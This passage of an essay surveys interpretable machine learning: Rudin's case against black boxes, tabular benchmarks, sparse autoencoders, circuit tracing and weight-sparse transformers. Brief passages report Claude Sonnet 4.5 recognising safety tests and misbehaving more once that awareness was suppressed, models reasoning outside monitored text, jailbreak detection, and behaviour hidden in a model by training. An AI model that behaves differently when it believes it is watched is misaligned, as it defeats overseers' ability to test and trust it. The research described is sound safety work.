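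Companies also defend secrecy by arguing that people would manipulate a model they could read. Rudin replies that such manipulation is a sign of bad design, since anything that raises a credit score should also make the person a better risk. That is a reasonable aim, but lenders have to work with the features they have. People can manipulate even a simple, well-established score, as in Lipton's example of borrowers who improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits.

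### Rudin's two mandates

None of these laws requires lenders to try an interpretable model first, but Rudin proposes two rules that would. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists might count as false advertising. To replace the lost licence fees, a funder could pay a model's developers a lump sum and release the model to the public. Rudin thinks this arrangement would attract academics and charitable foundations.

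The weaker rule would let organisations use black boxes but make them report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Buyers could then see how much accuracy they would gain from the black box, and developers would have to at least try interpretable methods.

Rudin concedes that the stricter rule could drive companies out of fields where machine learning would do some good if regulators applied it too broadly. Readable models also take more expert time and computation to build. She answers that in high-stakes decisions the harm from a flawed model outweighs the expense of an analyst's time, which is true for society as a whole. But the lender pays the analyst while the borrower suffers the harm, so the lender may see the rule only as an expense.

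"Equally well" is also hard to enforce. Suppose a black box has an error rate of 10.0% on 1,000 test cases and a scorecard has one of 10.6%, a difference well within the sampling error. A regulator who ignored small differences would ban the black box, while one who took the figures literally would allow it, so companies would have good reason to look for tiny accuracy gains in their black boxes. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as interpretable. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model adds up separate terms, as an interpretable model should, but it has more than 4,000 of them.

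The weaker rule avoids the ban but depends on an honest comparison. A company that wants to sell a network can spend months tuning it and only an afternoon on the scorecard. Efron suspected researchers of neglecting older methods in a similar way. Rudin expects fear of criticism to discourage this, but critics would need the data to build a better scorecard themselves, and lenders rarely publish their loan records.

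## Whether readable models have to be less accurate

Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes would apply only where a readable model performs equally well, so its effect depends on how often that happens. Breiman thought it was rare, while Rudin thinks it is normal for tabular data. The latest test results don't fully support either view.

### What the claim says

The accuracy-interpretability trade-off is the claim that a readable model must predict less well than a black box. One version is true by definition. A large enough network can reproduce any five-line scorecard, so the best possible network fits the training data at least as well as the best possible scorecard. But the extra flexibility also lets a network memorise that data, so this doesn't settle which model will do better on new applicants, or by how much.

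A restriction can even improve predictions if it is correct. *Breiman's two cultures* (2021), a reply to Breiman, recommends hybrids that build scientific knowledge of a process into a flexible model, and argues they can be both accurate and interpretable.

Any comparison of accuracy also depends on which readable model is used. Rudin suspects that Breiman saw a trade-off because his readable models were linear regressions and CART trees. She counts as simple any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including additive curves and optimised trees.

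Most comparisons use a fixed data set, so they don't count the ways a readable model can help people correct the data. From 2007 Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using dispatchers' typed trouble tickets and records of cables from as far back as the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and Rudin puts the differences between algorithms at 1% at most. Power engineers could read the regression, and their comments exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced. Correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. This is one project, described by someone who worked on it, and a good post-hoc explanation might have exposed some of the same errors.

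### COMPAS and the three-rule list

The three-rule CORELS list uses only age, sex and prior offences, while COMPAS uses more than 130 facts. According to Rudin, the two have similar true positive rates (the share of people later rearrested whom the tool flagged) and similar false positive rates (the share of people not rearrested whom it flagged) on the Broward County records.

The extra 127 or so facts did not visibly improve accuracy on these records. This is weaker evidence about black boxes in general, because experts designed COMPAS from surveys rather than using a learning algorithm to fit it to data. A well-tuned black box trained on the same records would be a stronger test. Rudin cites two studies that ran such tests, for several definitions of reoffending and many types of crime, and found standard and readable methods about equally accurate. Equal accuracy does not show that either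 tool is good enough to influence a bail decision.

The secrecy of COMPAS matters even if COMPAS and the three rules are equally accurate. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges are supposed to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A judge who can read the three rules can see that they don't include the charge.

Secrecy also made the dispute over race harder to settle. In 2016 ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. It relied partly on a surrogate, a linear model of the COMPAS scores, in which race still mattered after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so the surrogate's apparent effect of race may have come from age.

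Suppose, for example, that a tool scores people only by age, giving 8 points at 20, 3 at 30 and 2 at 40. Half of group X are 20 and half are 40, while everyone in group Y is 30. A linear model can reproduce every score exactly by starting at 14, subtracting 0.3 for each year of age and subtracting another 2 for members of group Y. The linear model has perfect fidelity, but it includes a group effect that the tool does not have.

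ProPublica's best-known finding was that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. This finding did not depend on the surrogate, and a tool can produce such a difference without using race. Rudin's objection therefore applies to the claim that COMPAS used race, but not to the complaint about unequal errors. The three-rule list may well have unequal errors too, but anyone can trace them to particular rules.

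### The FICO contest

In the 2018 competition for which FICO released its loan records, the organisers told entrants to train a black box to predict default and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead submitted a readable model, the additive one that combines ten small scores. Rudin writes that the organisers and judges had not asked for such a model because they had not expected anyone to manage it. FICO gave the entry its Recognition Prize.

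The prize shows that FICO valued the entry, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Rudin reports "no performance difference" between readable models and explained black boxes on the data, but gives no figures. With about 10,000 records, the sampling error of an error rate is at most half a percentage point, so researchers could detect a gap of two points but not one of a few tenths. Rudin cites two later studies of FICO data that also found no trade-off, both of which she co-wrote.

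These records suit readable models unusually well. The columns have clear meanings, and one of them, the external risk estimate, is the output of another scoring model, so the table already contained some of the complexity that a neural network might have supplied.

### How noise makes room for simple models

Rudin has a theory of why readable models are so often about as accurate as black boxes. It starts from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, the existence of many models with nearly equal accuracy. The Rashomon set contains all models whose accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best model's.

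The theory begins with noise in the data. Suppose 30 of every 100 borrowers with identical records default. No model can tell those 30 from the other 70, so even the best model is wrong about 30% of these borrowers. Noise also makes test results less certain. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points for a model that is wrong 30% of the time, but only 0.3 for one that is wrong 1% of the time. So when the data are noisy, many more models are practically tied with the best one.

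Noise also puts complex models at a disadvantage because they tend to memorise it, so the analyst moves to a simpler family of models. A larger share of the models in that smaller family do about equally well.

Finally, a large set of good models is likely to include simple ones. Rudin illustrates this with polynomials, whose degree limits how often their curves can bend. Any good high-degree curve has many neighbours that differ from it only slightly. If the set is large enough to contain them all, it probably contains a smoother, lower-degree curve that predicts almost as well and is easier to read.

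Rudin's two conditions are that the data are noisy enough to produce a large Rashomon set and that the simple family can approximate the complicated one. The second can fail even when the first holds. In the earlier example of borrowers with a new job or a new address but not both, suppose that 70% of them default, compared with 30% of everyone else. The problem is very noisy, since the best possible error is 30%. But neither a new job nor a new address helps predict default on its own, so an additive model with one curve per feature does no better than a coin toss. A tree with two levels of questions is also simple, and it reaches the best possible error, as does an additive model with a term for the pair.

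The theory also doesn't provide a way to find the simple model, and Rudin concedes that the search may be hard. It doesn't define how close two models' accuracies must be to count as equal, either. A difference of half a percentage point may matter to a lender with a million customers, but a researcher with 1,000 test cases could not detect it.

If several good models exist, someone has to choose between them. Critics of decision trees complain that a small change in the data can produce a completely different tree. Rudin considers this an advantage, because experts can pick whichever accurate tree makes most sense to them. Newer programs can list all the good sparse trees for a data set. But two trees with the same error rate may give a borrower different results, and she could be refused a loan because of an analyst's preference.

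### Noisy problems and settled ones

In 2025 Rudin used the theory to divide machine learning problems into noisy and non-noisy ones. In a noisy problem, such as predicting loan defaults or rearrests, the outcome is partly random even when every input is known. In a non-noisy problem, such as recognizing whether a picture contains a chair, the input determines the answer.

In her view, researchers misunderstood each other because they worked on different kinds of problem. Neural networks made enormous gains on images and language, which she classes as non-noisy. On noisy problems, she writes, they "haven't made a dent", and the theory explains why they can't. There is little accuracy left to gain on those problems, but readable models still offer a different benefit.

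If noise makes all good methods about equally accurate, no type of model should consistently be the most accurate on noisy tabular data. Benchmarks can test this prediction.

### Where readable models stand on tables now

The most careful current comparison is TabArena, a leaderboard by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), who examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They dropped duplicates, tables made from images, and data for which a random split into training and test cases would be unrealistic. Models predict a category in 38 of the remaining tasks and a number in the other 13, which are the regression tasks.

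TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. A model rated 400 points above another should win 10 of 11 comparisons with it. A random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1,000. The leaderboard also reports improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error on a task is lower than the model's, averaged over all tasks. A lower improvability is better.

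*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full leaderboard of 99 entries, many of which are versions of the same method. The table shows six of these entries. The ratings for the last four are for versions that the testers tuned and then blended from several settings.

| Model | Elo, all 51 tasks | Elo, 13 regression tasks | Improvability, all tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 2,395 | 4.4 |
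| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,948 | 2,269 | 3.3 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,515 | 17.1 |
| Explainable boosting machine (additive) | 1,254 | 1,150 | 20.6 |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 1,183 | 22.7 |
| Linear model | 988 | 435 | 33.8 |

The additive model was developed from the one in the pneumonia study. It rates higher than Breiman's random forest over all tasks combined, though the forest is slightly ahead on the regression tasks. Choosing the forest would therefore often have reduced accuracy as well as readability.

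LightGBM, which uses boosted trees, is 156 points ahead of the additive model, so the additive model should win about 29% of comparisons between them. The gap is 114 points on classification tasks and 365 on regression, where the additive model should win only about one comparison in nine. Linear models do far worse on regression, which supports Rudin's complaint that critics of readable models often test only the weakest kind.

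Tuning matters as much as the type of model. With default settings, LightGBM has a rating of 1,184, slightly below the additive model's 1,192. A bank that tuned only its additive model would probably conclude that the readable model was better than boosted trees, and a vendor that tuned only the boosted trees could just as easily get the opposite result.

### What foundation models changed

Tabular foundation models have overtaken boosted trees on the leaderboard. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developers train in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table, it takes the labelled rows and the unlabelled case together as input and returns a prediction without further training. TabPFN-3.5, one of the leading models, has 220 million adjustable numbers, and nobody can follow how such a network reaches a prediction.

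These models now win consistently. Jäger, Erickson and colleagues (2026) report in *TabPFN-3.5* that their company's best version beat the strongest model outside this class on 96% of TabArena's test splits. The top of the leaderboard also keeps changing. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a rating of 1,904 for a new model, still 94 points behind a recent version of LimiX-2. Rudin's statement that neural networks had made no noticeable progress on noisy problems is hard to defend for tabular data as a whole.

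Elo exaggerates the practical difference, however, because a win counts the same whether the margin is large or tiny. Improvability gives a better idea of the size of the difference. Suppose the best method on a yes-or-no task has an AUC of 0.900, and each model falls short of it by its average improvability on the classification tasks. Kumo-Tabular would then score about 0.894, LightGBM 0.876 and the additive model 0.872. Given 1,000 pairs of borrowers, each with one who defaulted and one who repaid, the additive model would rank about four more pairs wrongly than LightGBM, which a lender would hardly notice. It would rank about 22 more wrongly than Kumo-Tabular, a difference a lender might pay to avoid.

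Averages like these don't show how the gaps are distributed across tasks. Improvability is a relative measure, so an AUC of 0.998 where the best is 0.999 counts as a shortfall of 50%. Jäger and colleagues traced one of their own model's shortfalls mostly to two such tasks, detecting contaminants in hazelnut spread and predicting the bankruptcy of Polish companies, where AUCs exceed 0.997. By Rudin's theory, black boxes should gain most on tasks like these, where little error remains, and least on noisy ones. The leaderboard doesn't sort its tasks by noise, so we can't confirm this from its results.

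The foundation models' lead also shrinks on data that more closely resemble real use. BeyondArena, a companion benchmark with 142 data sets, includes tasks in which the test cases come from a later period or from a hospital or country absent from the training data. TabPFN-3.5 leads tuned, blended LightGBM by about 449 rating points on TabArena but 227 on BeyondArena, so its expected share of wins falls from 93% to 79%. Jäger and colleagues found that tuned, blended conventional networks still did best on grouped, temporal and very large data. The BeyondArena results that Cheng and colleagues list include linear models but no additive curves, so they do not show how a model like the pneumonia one would perform at a new hospital.

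### Trees, formulas and hard cases

The TabArena leaderboard does not include models made of a single decision tree, so the evidence on optimised trees comes from elsewhere. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared readable methods with each other, but not with black boxes, on 216 data sets. They tested nine methods on 137 regression tasks and seven on 79 yes-or-no tasks.

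Explainable boosting machines came first in regression, although one of the two statistical tests found no significant difference between them and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. In classification they had a slight lead, but the other methods overlapped too much to be ranked reliably. Only naive Bayes, a simple probability model that treats features as independent, was clearly worse. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which classifier would be most accurate from a table's size, balance and other properties, but mostly failed. These results fit Rudin's view that many models perform about equally well, at least among the readable ones.

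Their results for trees fit less well with Rudin's claim that there is "a world of difference" between a CART tree and an optimised one. Trees from GOSDT, a program that searches for the best sparse tree, were much smaller than ordinary greedy trees but slightly less accurate, and they took about 100 times as long to train. The test setup may have held GOSDT back, since it works only on yes-or-no features and each final training run was limited to 300 seconds. Still, on present evidence, the main benefit of optimising a tree is a smaller tree for people to read.

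The gap in performance between simple readable models and black boxes varies greatly between data sets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results for seven data sets as macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every category equal weight. On five of them, the better of logistic regression and a single tree scored 0.015 to 0.042 below XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. On the other two, it scored 0.098 and 0.190 below. An analyst who had seen only the first five might have concluded that readable models perform almost as well as black boxes.

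Interactions between features probably explain some of the large gaps in accuracy. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when outcomes depend mainly on combinations of many features, but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Adding terms for pairs of features helps, but a term for five features at once can't be drawn as a curve or heat map that a person could read.

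Foundation models may also help people build readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network that reads a table and returns the curves of an additive model in a single pass. A doctor can check the curves before using them, although nobody can follow how the network chose them. Users of other learned models rarely follow the training procedure either, so GAMformer is no worse in this respect.

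A black box can also be used to find out what accuracy is possible before settling on a readable model, a use Rudin accepts. This now takes little time, since TabPFN-3.5 needs about two seconds of training time per 1,000 rows on a modern GPU. A lender can learn in a few minutes roughly how much accuracy it would lose by using a scorecard, and then decide whether the scorecard is worth that loss.

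### Images and language

On raw data such as images and text, readable models are much less accurate than black boxes. No rule list, scorecard or additive model of pixels competes with deep networks at recognising objects. Even on Breiman's small pictures of handwritten digits, a single tree made nearly three times as many mistakes as a random forest. Nobody has built a readable model that translates a document or answers questions about it nearly as well as a large network does.

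An additive model for photographs of 200 by 200 pixels would need 40,000 curves, one for each pixel's brightness. But a dog can be light or dark and can stand anywhere in the picture, so nearly all the information for recognizing it is in combinations of thousands of pixels. This is an extreme case of the job-and-address problem.

This suggests that noise is not what separates images and language from tables. Predicting the next word in a sentence is a noisy problem by Rudin's definition, because the preceding words rarely settle what it will be. Large networks are still far better at this than any readable model, probably because her second condition fails, since no simple function of the preceding words comes close to what the network computes. A noisy outcome helps readable models only when the inputs are already meaningful.

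High accuracy on images can still be misleading. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on some of the images and indicated the type of machine, not the patient's condition. Some of a network's measured advantage may come from such cues and disappear at a hospital with different equipment. That is a reason to distrust particular accuracy figures, but it doesn't make a scorecard based on pixels any more useful.

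Rudin argues that image models can be interpretable without losing accuracy. Her main example is a network that compares parts of a bird photograph with typical parts from its training pictures. It is about as accurate as the black box it came from. The objection is that calling this network "interpretable" stretches the word. A person can see that the network matched one throat to another and can add up the weighted similarities. But the network measures similarity with many layers of learned features, which are as opaque as in any other deep network. In Lipton's terms, nobody could simulate the model, and only its last step is decomposable.

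Rudin concedes that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability and wants each field to choose its own. That is reasonable as engineering, since a birdwatcher may only need to see the matched throats. But letting each field choose weakens the general claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate, because researchers could call a network interpretable whenever some part of it makes sense to them. With tabular data, anyone can count the rules in a rule list and compare its errors with a black box's. A similar test for images would require researchers to decide beforehand how much of the computation a person must be able to follow.

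## Reading networks from the inside and training them to be readable

### From one prediction to the whole computation

In 1986, people could still follow everything a small neural network did. The symmetry network in "Learning representations by back-propagating errors" took a row of six pixels, each on or off, and detected whether the right half mirrored the left. It had two inner units. In simplified form, one gave the left pixels weights of 1, 2 and 4 and the right pixels weights of −4, −2 and −1. The symmetrical row on-off-on-on-off-on gives 1 + 4 − 4 − 1 = 0, while on-off-on-off-on-on gives 1 + 4 − 2 − 1 = 2. Each of the eight possible left halves has a different total, so only its mirror image cancels it exactly. The second unit had the same weights with the signs reversed, so any asymmetrical row activated one of the two. The output unit was on only when both were off.

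This explanation covers all 64 possible rows, whereas a saliency map or a list of SHAP values accounts for one prediction. According to Bau, the researchers, who had no users to reassure, were looking for a plausible model of the human brain and wanted to know whether it could learn a sensible algorithm from examples alone.

Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues tried the same kind of reading on a much larger network in *Zoom In* (2020). They studied InceptionV1, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and looked for circuits, which are groups of neurons and the weights that connect them. One neuron responded to cars. Its incoming weights were positive for a window detector near the top of an area and for a wheel detector near the bottom. From those weights, a reader can predict that an upside-down car will activate the neuron less.

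*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as breaking a network into components that people can understand, then reasoning from those components to the behaviour of the whole. Many neurons, which seemed the obvious components, respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

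### More concepts than neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons because it represents each concept with a combination of neurons instead of a single one. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network that represents 400 features with 30 neurons.

A smaller example has two neurons and three concepts. Concept A sets the two neurons to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these pairs are 120 degrees apart. The next layer checks for a concept by multiplying the two activations by that concept's pair of numbers and adding the results. If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and the layer can set negative readings to zero. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings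 for A and B fall to 0.5 each. This works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

No one can tell B from C by looking at the first neuron alone, because it has the same value for both. If real networks work like this, researchers have to find the arrows before they can read the networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them. Its input is a list x of the model's activations at one layer, for one token (a word or part of a word). From x it calculates a much longer list f of feature strengths, none of them negative and most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training minimises

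‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for every active feature. A person or another language model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature, for example "legal language".

The second term is the lasso penalty. In a linear model, this penalty restricts the model itself, but here it restricts only the sparse autoencoder's description of the language model. Changing λ doesn't affect the language model's predictions or how many of its neurons are active.

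The penalty can distort that description. Suppose a feature's direction is right and its true strength is 3. If f is the estimated strength, the autoencoder minimises (3 − f)² + λf, so with λ = 1 the best estimate is 2.5 instead of 3. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduce this error in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by deciding which features are on separately from estimating their strength, and penalising only the decision.

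Another distortion, the merging of separate concepts into one feature, is harder to remove. In the two-neuron example, describing (0.5, 0.87) as A plus B incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a single feature that points in exactly that direction incurs only λ. If A and B often occur together, the penalty favors learning one feature for the pair, even if the model represents them as separate concepts.

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data with known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Researchers have also fitted autoencoders to networks with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues tested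 saliency maps, and found that the usual summary scores often fail to distinguish learned computation from artefacts.

### Tracing circuits in a commercial model

In 2025 Anthropic researchers linked features into step-by-step accounts of how a commercial language model reached an answer. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a block of the network instead of reconstructing its activations. Replacing the original blocks with transcoders let them graph which features contributed to which others for a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

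This result is convincing because the replacement changed the answer as expected from the graph. But the researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of their prompts, and said that even their successful cases covered a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes two technical limits of the graphs. They do not fully explain attention, the step that determines which earlier words the model draws on. The connections between features are also noisy when measured over text in general, so researchers need a new graph for each prompt. A field that set out to explain whole computations has therefore partly returned to explaining one prediction at a time, though in far more detail than SHAP. An earlier method based on autoencoder features produced circuits with thousands of features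 and hundreds of thousands of connections, too many for anyone to check by reading.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

Sparse autoencoders also did badly on a practical test. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect prompts seeking help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. Some test prompts included jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals) that had not appeared in training. Others looked harmful but only asked for something like putting a text in capitals.

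The team compared classifiers based on a few readable autoencoder features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's raw activations. The probe was almost perfect, even on new kinds of prompt. The team had expected the feature-based classifiers to do better on these because they would pick up fewer accidental patterns. A classifier with one feature could not even fit the training prompts. One with about 20 features fitted them but did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap. A linear probe given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, so the reconstruction had probably lost information about harmful intent.

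The autoencoder was useful in one respect. Its features revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket, and the team corrected the data. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect such accidental patterns about as well.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the test did not measure what sparse autoencoders were supposed to offer. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a better classifier than a linear probe. He thinks interpretability is most useful where people cannot collect the labelled examples a probe needs. In one of his experiments, a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies also relied on gender. A person could find the gender features and switch them off without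 any examples that separated gender from profession. Marks acknowledged, however, that deleting gendered words had since turned out to work well on that task too.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that the team had changed its mind because of several failed applications, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoder had missed the right concept. Marks is right that one classification task cannot show whether a decomposition is complete. But for a company that needs a detector, the probe is still cheaper and better.

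*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed its whole approach by December 2025. The researchers regretted spending much of 2024 raising reconstruction scores at a given level of sparsity, because they never learned how much reconstruction error was acceptable or what a better score would let anyone do. They now start from a task with a measurable outcome and try the simplest method first.

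Their model case came from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved 0% of the time, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a direction in its activations. Subtracting that direction made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The subtraction worked at least as well as using features from sparse autoencoders, and it didn't require a full account of the network.

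Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team long aimed to decompose models completely but now concentrates on work likely to help safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more.

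### Single neurons reconsidered

In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons, which superposition was supposed to have made unreadable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of ordinary neurons could be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. This removes one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder.

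In October, Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Two projects in 2023 had found almost the opposite. In one, the median neuron in a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In the other, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable.

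Better tools and newer networks may explain part of the difference. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons whose function expands during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An observer who saw only the first and last stages would call it polysemantic. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

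The essay also withdraws some of the evidence from *Zoom In*. In 2019 Olah and Cammarata found a car feature spread over several dog neurons and took this as a sign that the network was storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination.

The 90% figure depends on how much counts as one job. A neuron that responds to Donald Trump and more weakly to the people around him could count as having one job or two, depending on how strict the rater is. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

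In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. When they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and gave these to another model, which could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though this test was easy because the alternative was random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and used its description to simulate its strong activations token by token, which undid 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

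A neuron's effect on the output can be easier to understand than the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

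*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply published in November, gives reason for caution about scale. It measures how many neurons a model has to keep per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Across 23 open models, larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply also points out that the 7.8% kept in the Goodfire experiment leaves out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

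These findings are compatible, because a neuron can have a clear function even if a model needs hundreds of thousands of them to predict the next word. At one neuron per second, a person would need more than three days to go through 286,000. In Lipton's terms, the 2026 evidence suggests that large networks are more decomposable than researchers believed, although no person could simulate one.

Readable neurons already have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in a model by further training.

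### Networks built around parts and concepts

Some researchers prefer to restrict a network during training rather than search for its structure afterwards, which applies the older idea of interpretability by design to deep learning. One example is the bird classifier that Rudin recommends, called a prototype network because it matches photographs to typical parts. *This Looks Like That* (2018), which introduced the design, reports that it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes.

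A concept-bottleneck network first predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen, such as "black wing" and "hooked bill", and then works out the species from those predictions alone. A birdwatcher who sees that the network got the wing colour wrong can correct it and get a new answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the error on bird species was about 20% to 24%, depending on the training method, compared with roughly 17% for an ordinary network. On X-rays of arthritic knees, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, probably because radiologists' concepts contain most of what matters for grading a knee. The method also takes more labour, since someone has to label every concept in the training pictures. The concept scores may also be harder to interpret than they look. If "black wing" can take any value between 0 and 1, the network can learn to use small differences in that value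 to pass on other information about the bird.

This problem is harder for language models built around concepts, because no list of named concepts contains everything needed to choose the next word. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) therefore adds unlabelled units alongside the named ones for text generation. People can see and adjust the named units, but the unlabelled ones also influence every word. A related design, the Backpack language model (2023), builds its predictions from a fixed set of sense vectors for each word, to which people can assign meanings afterwards. It needed 170 million parameters to match the loss of an ordinary model with 124 million.

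### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with almost all the weights set to zero. Their approach needs no list of concepts. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few connections for a person to follow.

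The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks to test them. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed the task when they froze everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same prediction loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network,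 so the 32 outside this circuit presumably matter for other tasks.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. With two open brackets, the average is 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The researchers therefore predicted that a long nested list would make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

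However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. If a dense model cost $1 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. When total model size was fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of non-zero weights had both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that networks of this kind will become cheap enough. For language models, then, there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability at any given budget, whether or not one exists for models of loan records.

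Even at this price, much of the network remains unexplained. The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to cover more by testing single weights automatically. They removed a weight, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

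recovery = 1 − (remaining rise in loss) / (full rise in loss)

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, recovery is 0.8. A rule passed if recovery was at least 0.75, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 0.25, and the rule applied to at most half of the text. The last two conditions exclude rules that achieve high recovery by applying to nearly all of the text.

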